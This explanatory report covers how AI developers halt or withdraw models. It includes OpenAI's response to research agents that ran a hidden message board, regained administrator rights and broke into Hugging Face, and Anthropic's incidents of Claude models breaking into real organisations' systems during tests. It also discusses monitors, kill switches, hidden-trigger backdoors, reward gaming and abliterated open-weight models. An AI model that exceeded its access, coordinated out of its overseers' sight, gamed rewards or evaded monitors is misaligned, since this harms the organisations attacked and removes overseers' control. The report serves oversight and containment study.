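| 20 July | Blocked new runs, ended six agent-created workloads, disabled 311 message repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts | The same models in other research |
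| By 23 July | Reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down, and locked their weights | Related training and inference, and a checkpoint nobody had found |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference of the research model and its derivatives | The missing checkpoint |
| 29 July | Found and shut down that checkpoint | Nothing more that OpenAI has reported |

Stopping the runs kept the agents from taking further steps, but the evaluation could have launched new agents. OpenAI therefore made ExploitGym fail whenever someone tried to start it, and removed it from the list of available evaluations. The six workloads were groups of containers that agents had started on OpenAI's servers, and like the script in the shop example, they could keep running after the agents had stopped. The 22 accounts could have given later agents administrator rights again.

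The message repositories let later agents continue the work of earlier ones. According to Redwood Research's account, a later group rediscovered the board after 13 July and adopted its predecessors' method for proving who had written a message. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory. If OpenAI had ended every running agent but left these files in place, the next agents it started might have continued the work.

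Responders also cut the research environment's outbound network access and began rebuilding the compromised server cluster. Rebuilding takes longer than deleting the known accounts and programs, but it can also remove undiscovered ones that intruders with administrator rights may have left.

These measures dealt with only one evaluation. Researchers could still run the same model on other tasks, and its tendency to work around obstacles did not depend on ExploitGym, so OpenAI then shut down the whole model family and locked its weights. It moved the checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

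OpenAI had to stop training as a separate step, because a model also runs as an agent with tools during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a developer rewards it for completing tasks. The first message board had appeared in such a training run, months before any agent entered Hugging Face. Continued training could also have strengthened the behaviour. OpenAI stopped derivative models too, presumably because a model built from the first one might have learned the same behaviour.

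The entries for 23 and 25 July are hard to reconcile. If staff had shut down every workload in the family by 23 July, it is unclear what training and inference they stopped two days later. Some of it may have belonged to derivatives that OpenAI didn't count as part of the family. Or individual teams may have reported their own work finished before the company imposed a general stop.

OpenAI describes the checkpoint it shut down on 29 July as "low-traffic", so the checkpoint was evidently still receiving some requests. Staff who start with the most heavily used copies of a model will find one like this last. To be sure of stopping every copy, an operator needs an inventory of all checkpoints, including little-used derivatives and experiments, that lists where each is stored and which jobs can load it. OpenAI either had no complete inventory or did not use one that covered this checkpoint.

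One checkpoint stayed in service for six days after OpenAI had reported the family shut down, even though conditions also favoured finding every copy. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model, no customer depended on it, and the whole company was working on the response.

The dates of the halt come from OpenAI's account. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its key findings, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues covered events only up to 13 July and excluded OpenAI's response.

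OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, although other models had driven the attack. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had committed to a two-week pause and moved staff to security and safety work in the meantime. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

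### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's main change was to monitor its research agents as they work. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI already had automated monitors reading this reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in the evaluations involved in the incident. It now requires the monitors for all training and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For GPT-6 Astra-class models, it requires them for all inference with tools.

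The monitors are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the responders cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

| Measure | Status on 26 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions in tool-using training and evaluations | Required for models at or above GPT-5.6 Sol's level |
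| Paging at any hour for the most severe alerts | In use |
| Pause unless responders establish a false alarm within 30 minutes | In use, as an instruction to staff |
| Tools to halt evaluations by workload, agent or task type | In development |
| Automatic end to an evaluation when nobody answers a page | In development |
| Detailed rules on who may stop a run or approve a restart | In development |
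| Fully automatic shutdown for severe problems | A long-term goal |

OpenAI had extended monitoring to Astra's external users by September, but it does not appear to have announced completing any of the last four measures since August. In late 2026, it therefore still seems to depend on a person to answer the page and stop the run.

Under the new rule, responders on 19 July might have paused the evaluation before the worst of the damage. If the 12:03 alert had paged them immediately, they would have had until 12:33 to rule out a real problem, more than two hours before agents read the stored secrets. If the page had gone out 30 minutes late, the deadline would have been 13:03. They would still have had to know which runs to pause, and on the day they took hours to begin stopping any. With a tool that halts evaluations by type, they could stop every cybersecurity evaluation first and then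 look for the source.

It's less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The responders knew at that point that the alert was genuine and which evaluation had caused it, so they could not have dismissed it as false. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and staff who considered the activity normal for a hacking test might have rated it lower. OpenAI is now defining severity levels, and the behaviours that may require escalation include attempts to cross security boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents.

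The planned rules on decisions cover stops and restarts, who can isolate systems, and who coordinates notices to affected companies. The restart on 7 July is a good argument for covering restarts, because the people who handled the outage lacked information that colleagues already had. Requiring the safety, security and research teams to agree before a restart would at least have brought that information together.

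OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was unauthorised. But OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation, so their success here is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar incident. The claim also covers only alerting the team, not stopping the agents, and in June the agents kept running after an alert reached the right people.

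### How Anthropic and Meta stopped theirs

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began reviewing its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It stopped them all the same day, when it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. A mistake in a testing partner's setup had left the models connected to the internet. The models wrote, and may have believed, that they were in a simulation.

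Anthropic acted quickly, but the halt affected only future tests. The runs behind the three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, had finished long before. One of the earlier attacks involved a malicious software package, which the public registry's security systems removed after about an hour. By then, 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. As at Hugging Face, an outside organisation had contained part of the damage before the developer knew about it.

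In another incident, an internal research model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic later tested whether it would do so reliably by restarting it from different points in the same run. The model usually continued the attack, so the original stop may have been luck. In a fourth incident, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it could not abort its task. An agent that cannot end an impossible exercise may keep looking for ways to complete it. OpenAI had a similar problem in July, when 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that none of its models had ever solved. OpenAI now plans to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

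Anthropic at first missed the January incident because its search of about 141,000 runs left out some that also had internet access. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no further cases as serious. OpenAI had similarly left a checkpoint off its list of models, and both companies announced results before they knew their lists were incomplete.

Anthropic chose to stop individual tasks automatically, while OpenAI planned tools that would halt whole groups of agents at once. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment or for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the agent's tool can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. By 31 August, Anthropic was using the classifier in internal cybersecurity evaluations and a modified version in higher-risk training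 environments. The modification was meant to avoid teaching models to evade the classifier. At that time, OpenAI still relied on staff to order a pause.

Anthropic's later tests support stopping an action as it happens. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents. Separate monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious package case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitors to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI's monitors examine actions as well as reasoning, so they might do better, but the result shows the risk of relying on a model's own description of what it is doing.

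Anthropic paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it added the classifier, and some were still closed at the end of August. Earlier, in February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview and returned to a previous checkpoint after the model began to game its rewards. It did this before anyone outside the company was affected. Anthropic could go back because it had noticed the behaviour during training and still had a checkpoint from before the behaviour began.

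Meta has published much less. In early August it confirmed that one of its models had reached the internet during a test and broken into another company's service. It blamed a misconfiguration by the testing company Irregular and promised a report when its investigation was complete (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*). Irregular told Reuters that this was the same fault Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier (Reuters, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). Meta's statement, as reported, did not give the time of the attack, its discovery or the end of the run, so its response can't be compared with OpenAI's five and a half hours. In a letter to Meta's chief executive on 7 August, the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned whether the company's real-time detection was adequate.

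The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had its own incident that week and said it contained the agents within about an hour of discovering what they were doing. That is faster than OpenAI was on 19 July, but the institute also described the agents' activity as "sustained", so they had been active for some time before anyone noticed.

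## Can a developer turn off copies that run on customers' systems?

A developer can close its own endpoint without asking anyone. To stop a copy on somebody else's hardware, it may need the operator's help, a network connection or an expiry date set in advance. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department went to court in a dispute that was partly about whether the company had any such way to stop the copies of Claude on the military's classified networks.

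### Four places a copy can run

A cloud company that serves a developer's model keeps a copy of the weights in its own data centers. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS puts that copy in accounts the developer cannot access. AWS can stop the model for every customer at once, without their consent or any change to their software, but the developer has to ask AWS to do so, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

A dedicated deployment serves a single customer. Sometimes the customer only reserves capacity and the cloud company still runs the servers, so stopping the model works the same way. In other cases the model runs on servers in the customer's own cloud account, usually in a sealed package that lets the customer use the weights without reading them. The customer decides when those servers start and stop. The cloud company could suspend the account, but the developer can intervene only if the package has to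 contact the developer from time to time. Customers who choose this arrangement for privacy often block such contact.

Armed forces, intelligence agencies and some banks want to run models on hardware in their own buildings, with no link to outside networks. Google sells Gemini in this form. Someone carries the weights in and installs them, and does the same for later versions, because the developer cannot send anything to the machine over a network.

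Small models can also run on a phone or in a browser. Google's Chrome can download one called Gemini Nano to a user's computer, where it works offline. Although the weights are on a huge number of devices, the developer may have more control over them than over weights on one disconnected server, because most phones and browsers install updates automatically. An update can delete the model or stop the application from loading it.

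| Where the copy runs | Who holds the weights | Who can stop it directly | What the developer needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's service | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company's cooperation |
| The customer's cloud account | The customer, usually in sealed form | The customer, or the cloud company by suspending the account | A connection the customer allows, or the customer's consent |
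| Disconnected hardware | The customer | People on the site | The customer's consent, or an expiry date set beforehand |
| A phone or browser | Each device | The user, or whoever controls the updates | A connection and an update |

### Expiry dates, keys and updates

A licence that expires is the simplest way to stop a copy the developer can't reach. The developer signs a file containing an end date, and the software that runs the model compares that date with the machine's clock and won't start once the date has passed. This works without a connection, but the developer has to choose the date before it knows whether anything will go wrong. If it issues a one-year licence and finds a dangerous flaw after two months, it must persuade the customer to stop or wait ten more months for the licence to expire.

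On a connected machine, the developer can issue short licences that renew automatically. Suppose each licence lasts 24 hours and the software renews it every hour. If the developer stops renewing it or the customer's connection fails, the copy shuts down within a day. A hospital would want a longer licence to get through an outage, but the developer would then have to wait longer for the copy to shut down in an emergency. The developer could also send a stop command, which would work at once on a cooperative customer's machine. A customer who wanted to keep the model running could block the command and run the model until the licence expired.

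The customer also controls the machine that runs the check, so a skilled administrator might set the clock back or edit the software to skip it. A contract discourages honest customers from doing this, but it won't stop someone who stole their copy.

Encrypting the weights makes tampering harder. The file on the disk is unreadable without a key, and the developer can have a server release the key only to a machine whose chip proves that the machine is running approved software. Withholding the key prevents a copy from starting, but a copy that is already running may continue until somebody restarts it, because its weights are already decrypted in memory. On a disconnected site, the key has to be stored on the site, so the developer can't withhold it. Researchers with physical access have also extracted secrets from several kinds of protected chip.

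Forced updates work best on phones and browsers. Even there, some devices are switched off or offline, and a company's IT department may delay updates for testing. If 100 million phones hold a model and 95% update within two weeks, five million still have the old version at that point.

An update channel also lets whoever controls it change the software. In 2020, US agencies discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software, which the agencies had installed themselves. The Defense Department eventually relied on a similar fear in its case against Anthropic.

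### Could Anthropic switch off Claude in a classified network?

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. The next day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was having Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts.

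The department based the designation on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote on 2 March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. In a court declaration on 17 March, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would "alter or even shut off" the department's use of Claude before or during an operation.

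Anthropic told the appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch" and no access to Claude once the department had deployed it (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed account of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic hands a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors, and its role in deployment ends there. It can't "access, alter, or shut down" the deployed model or see what users ask. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had no technical way to enforce the contract's ban on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

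This evidence covers only the copies that the department and its contractors ran for national security work. Anthropic has far more control over its ordinary service. In June, while the case was in progress, it withdrew Fable 5 from every customer. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this. The Pentagon cited the episode against Anthropic, but the commercial version has safeguards that Claude Gov either lacks or has in a weaker form.

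Michael also objected to what he called an "approval role" for Anthropic in military decisions. By his account, the company's leaders suggested at a meeting in December 2025 that the department could call them during an operation to ask for an exception to one of the red lines. He said that on another occasion an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports that Anthropic put into the record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified no attempt by the company to stop it. A commander might still object to having to make such a call, even if the company could not switch anything off.

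### From the off switch to the next version

The government soon dropped its claim about a remote shutdown. In his next declaration on 24 March, a week after the first, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They said the department instead feared that Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training it to behave in ways the department had not approved.

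The Justice Department's Sharon Swingle warned the appeals court in May of restrictions embedded in the software "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission.

Anthropic can't send a small correction to a deployed Claude model, as a software company might send a patch. It has to train a new model. The department and its cloud providers then test that model before they decide whether to install it, and the department can refuse. But the model is a file of numbers that nobody can read line by line. A developer could train a model to misbehave only when it sees a rare phrase or situation, and testers who never tried that trigger would not find the problem.

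The same is true of a model from any other developer. In California, Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had conceded this and had offered no evidence that its tests were too weak to catch tampering. The concern about hidden behaviour is reasonable, but it justifies stronger testing of every supplier's models more than it justifies excluding one supplier.

### What the two courts accepted

The department had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts. Lin set aside the first designation on 27 August. She treated it as undisputed that Anthropic had no access to deployed copies, and wrote that the Pentagon had misunderstood how the technology worked and that Anthropic could have corrected the error if asked. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that openly insisting on contract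 terms did not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. It applied a broader 2018 law, under which the risk can come from "any person" who might manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority assumed that Anthropic's intentions were noble but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

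The majority responded to the point about the kill switch that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this reasoning, the department could keep an old copy that Anthropic could not interfere with, but the copy would become outdated and the department would need a better one from Anthropic. Lin had considered the same dependence and drawn the opposite conclusion, because the department chooses when to install a new version and can test it first.

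Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

The two rulings differ more on the law than on the technology. Neither depends on a finding that Anthropic could switch off Claude in a classified network. The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

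The second designation remains in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, Vincent (2026) reported for DefenseScoop. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. In the California case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported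 that the government was expected to appeal.

### How the Pentagon phased Claude out

On 27 February, President Donald Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Defense Department and others that depended on it six months. Some civilian agencies acted within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude that day, and the General Services Administration said it was suspending all Anthropic models on its shared AI service. Those agencies only had to block access to the model or remove it from a list of available models.

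The Defense Department had built Claude into systems used for military work. In early March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by the start of September. Lin temporarily blocked the designation on 26 March, but her order still allowed the department to change suppliers by lawful means, and the department continued to do so.

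The department missed the deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Months earlier, staff had moved the work on Maven, a military intelligence platform run by Palantir. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude. A Korean account of that report attributed the delay to Claude's presence in several systems (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

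The removal therefore took about seven months from Trump's order. An operator with access to the servers could have stopped the model in minutes, so nearly all of this time went into replacing it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was not a neutral judge, because Palantir had to make part of the change itself, but a gradual replacement would be expected to cause less disruption than a sudden stop. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever supplied it, and now wanted several.

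The government's actions during these months fit poorly with its stated fear of a shutdown. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep providing service for up to six months, and Trump threatened it with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help with the transition. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another supplier. If officials had expected Anthropic to disable Claude during an operation, they would have had strong reasons to remove it from combat systems before negotiating.

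The ban also did not cover everything contractors made with Claude. Government lawyers told the California court that the designation under the narrower law would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Code that Claude had written could therefore stay in use after the model was removed.

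### Why a remote off switch divides developer and customer

Suppose Anthropic had discovered in 2025 that Claude Gov gave dangerously wrong answers in some rare situation. It could have warned the department and its contractors, but only they could have stopped the model. Anthropic would also have been less likely to discover the problem, because it couldn't see the prompts or the risk scores. A developer that gives up remote control of a copy usually also loses much of the evidence it would need to decide when to use that control.

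A military customer has good reasons to insist that the developer have no way to stop the model remotely. If the developer can stop it, so can a hacker who steals the developer's credentials, or an employee who disagrees with a war. Stopping the model by mistake during an operation could get people killed. The customer may also worry that the developer could threaten a shutdown in a negotiation, even if it never carries one out.

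Leaving the switch with the customer solves the commander's problem, but then the stop depends on the customer agreeing that there is a danger. The developer and customer could instead share control. The developer could send a signed warning that the customer's staff must confirm before the model stops, or issue a licence that expires after several months unless both sides renew it. A customer that keeps a second supplier's model ready, as the Pentagon now intends to do, can also accept a stop more easily because its work can continue.

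The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make suppliers reluctant to offer a remote off switch. If a supplier's power to stop its product from working can count as a supply chain risk regardless of motive, a company with a working switch would fit the definition more easily than Anthropic did. The ruling allows the defense secretary to exclude such a supplier but does not require it, so the department could still agree to a switch that worked only when its own staff confirmed the shutdown. A company that built a switch without the department's agreement would risk losing its defense contracts.

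## Can a model be withdrawn after its weights are published?

Anthropic at least knew who held the military's copies of Claude, but a developer that publishes a model's weights usually doesn't know who has downloaded them. It can make the weights harder to find, but it can't shut down copies on other people's machines. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls a downloaded model "impossible to retract".

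### What a publisher can still do

Publishers usually put weights in a repository, a set of files with its own web address, on a site such as Hugging Face. They can delete the repository in minutes. After that, people who follow the old link and programs that try to download the model from it get an error.

A publisher can put later versions under a stricter licence, but the new terms don't apply to files it has already released. Two common open licences, MIT and Apache 2.0, let anyone copy, change and redistribute a model. Apache 2.0 expressly makes that permission irrevocable for people who follow its terms.

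The licence also limits takedown notices, which ask a website to remove material that infringes the sender's copyright. A publisher has little ground to complain if its own licence allowed the copying, and lawyers disagree over whether copyright covers weights. Hugging Face accepts notices by email and can remove content or suspend accounts. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, which tracks the company's rules, an uploader can send a counter-notice, and the files may then return unless the claimant takes legal action within 14 US business days. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to these rules by October 2026.

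Takedown notices have been rare. Hugging Face's public log, *Takedown notices*, lists 15 from June 2022 to July 2024, with senders including Meta, The New York Times and the Pokémon Company. The site now hosts more than two million models.

| Publisher's action | What it affects | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the repository | New downloads from that address | Earlier downloads and other people's uploads |
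| Change the licence | Later versions | Versions released under the old licence |
| Send takedown notices | Copies on sites that comply | Private copies, and copies the licence allows |
| Ask hosting companies to stop running the model | Customers of companies that agree | Other hosts, and anyone with suitable hardware |

None of these actions removes modified versions of the model either. People compress a model by storing each of its numbers less precisely, or fine-tune it, and then upload the result under a new name. A site that searches for exact copies of the original won't find these versions because their contents differ. Some fine-tuned versions are adapters, small files that contain only the changes and need the original model to work. Deleting the original can break an adapter, but only until its user finds another copy of the original.

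### LLaMA, WizardLM-2 and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later, a link to the whole package appeared on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, which lets users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server that Meta could get shut down.

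Meta tried to have copies removed from websites. Hugging Face logged a takedown notice from Meta on 6 March. Meta (2023) wrote to GitHub on 20 March about one repository, and GitHub applied the notice to 403 repositories. Meta's agent had alleged that most of the repository's forks, the linked copies that other users make through GitHub, also infringed Meta's copyright. GitHub could find the forks because its records connected them to the original, but no such record connects a separate upload or a file on somebody's disk.

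In June, two US senators complained that LLaMA had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023)). Yet Meta had an unusually strong legal position because it had not given the public permission to share the model.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024, with the smallest and largest of its three planned versions under Apache 2.0, which permits redistribution. They deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. Microsoft's rules required its Deployment Safety Board to approve any model before release, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). But several people had already downloaded the weights and uploaded them again, and nobody could then effectively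 remove the model from the internet, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*.

The deletion made it harder to tell which copies were genuine. On 26 April, ethanc8 (2024) listed several replacements in *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* and warned that they might not match the originals. Another user, gobean, posted a copy of the smallest version downloaded on release day, calling it the only set of weights they trusted. That copy was still on Hugging Face a year later. Withdrawing a model this way can therefore leave users less protected if they keep using it but can no longer compare their copy with the official one.

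Runway, a company that makes AI image and video tools, removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, after the model had been public for almost two years. Stanford researchers had found child abuse images in LAION, a dataset used to train several image generators, and had identified this model as the most popular one for making explicit imagery. One of the researchers, David Thiel, wanted such "tainted models" withdrawn from distribution. Runway instead described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

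Within about ten days of the removal, other users had put the model back on Hugging Face. In November 2025, their repository, *SD v1.5*, showed 2.36 million downloads over roughly the previous month. In July 2025, a user who got a 404 error from Runway's old address asked for help on Hugging Face's forum, and a reply pointed to the copy (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*).

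Stability AI, which had funded the model, asked Hugging Face to take it down in October 2022. Hugging Face marked the repository as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, according to the discussion thread *Report : Legal issue(s)*. The model stayed up until Runway itself removed it.

### Removals in 2025 and 2026

People now copy models early because they expect them to disappear. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, a model that generates speech and can imitate a person's voice. By 4 September, Microsoft had taken down the original repository and a volunteer had made a backup. The next day, Microsoft (2025) said that people had used the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" and that it had removed the speech-generation code. A converted copy of the larger model, *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*, was still available in August 2026.

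*Mage-Flow*, another Microsoft model removed from Hugging Face, is available as an unmodified copy from a user's archive. The user cites the MIT licence as permission to share it, so Microsoft would struggle to object on copyright grounds.

Advance notice can defeat a removal by giving people time to copy the model. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models that recreate real people's likenesses. Payment processors had pressed it to act because people used the site's models to make pornography of others without their consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short time before it deleted the models, and its users organised an archive. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models were on Hugging Face by July. Giving 60 days' notice, which helps businesses replace a retired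 model, would also give archivists ample time to copy a dangerous one.

Hosts sometimes remove a modified version of a model without a request from the original publisher. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that was described in its name as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration alters a model's weights so that it rarely refuses a request. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that another abliterated GLM-5.3 by the same creator was still available in November, although users had to accept conditions first. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safeguards removed.

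Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers, but a model that no longer refuses requests may not have been made for that purpose. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the tool merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Hugging Face didn't explain why it removed one model and left the others. If it based the decision on the model's name, an uploader could avoid removal by choosing a milder name.

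### Large models run in fewer places

File size largely determines who can run a model, because a chip needs enough memory for the weights and some working space. The figures below are from September 2026 and come from *The permanence layer for sovereign AI* by Pirate Face, a site that offers open-weight models through BitTorrent. The download numbers appear to come from Hugging Face. A seeder is a participant who shares a complete copy. The hardware column contains estimates based on file size.

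| Model | File size | Downloads | Seeders | Hardware with enough memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, a compressed version | 12 GB | 1.2 million | 3 | A gaming graphics card with 16 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the original | 56 GB | 7.3 million | 7 | One data-center chip with 80 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 497,000 | 1 | A server with eight 141 GB chips |

Qwen3.8-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has about 27 billion weights. The original file uses about 16 bits for each weight. The compressed version uses about 3.5, which makes the model somewhat less accurate but small enough to run on a home computer. Download counts overstate the number of separate copies, since one automated system may download the same file many times. Even if only one download in a hundred produced a lasting copy, the compressed version alone would be on 12,000 machines. Nobody can count all the models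 derived from a published one, because many never leave their makers' computers.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is too large for nearly all private owners to run, so most people who want to use it need a company to run it for them, and that company can refuse. A cloud company that rents out servers could also refuse if it knew what its customer was running. But a customer who loads a private copy onto a rented server doesn't have to disclose it, so the cloud company may see only that the server is busy. For that reason, some proposals for emergency control focus on the chips.

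The archives also favour small models. Pirate Face promises files that "can never be taken down", yet it apparently had one seeder for the DeepSeek model and can still draw on Hugging Face for downloads. In *LibreAGI*, 박정환 (2026) examined a members-only archive that gives extra credit to anyone who shares the last copy of a model. Its public catalogue held 33 models on 30 November, none larger than 84.5 GB, and 23 of them were abliterated. All the originals were still on Hugging Face. A volunteer group there, *backups*, keeps a copy of the much larger DeepSeek-R1-0528. The group asks Hugging Face on its page not to delete it, but the copy offers little protection if Hugging Face itself removes the model.

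A takedown might therefore make a very large model scarce if it came early and hosting companies cooperated. In the two cases where a hosting company's response is recorded, the company kept offering the model. OctoAI had just launched the largest WizardLM-2 model when Microsoft withdrew it. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* still invited readers to try the model, and reported results for the kind of test Microsoft had missed. DeepInfra's *stable-diffusion-v1-5* still listed Runway's model a year after its removal. Neither host faced an emergency, and both might have acted differently if people had been using the model to attack hospitals. Even then, a publisher that had used a permissive licence could only ask hosts to stop offering the model.

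Removing a published model from the main sites that host it may still be worthwhile, even though a determined group needs only one surviving copy. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

### Caution before release, and freedom from an off switch

When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users, OpenAI could restore the previous version. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar comparison and puts gpt-oss-120b's downloads at over three million a month. If a fault appears after publication, the developer can release a corrected version, but people who prefer the faulty one can keep it. As with Claude Gov, the developer can't see how people use the model, though it can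 look for similar abuse on its own hosted models or examine published models derived from it.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that every step before release matters more because release is irreversible. Pre-release tests have to cover the modified versions other people can make, as well as the version the developer publishes. In September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, the model complied with every harmful request when its safety restrictions were removed.

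One reply is that holding back a model achieves little when similar models are already public. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found that it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Leading Chinese open-weight models did about as well. This is a fair argument about the extra risk from one release, but each publisher can make it in turn while the best public model keeps improving. The argument also doesn't apply to the first published model with a particular dangerous ability.

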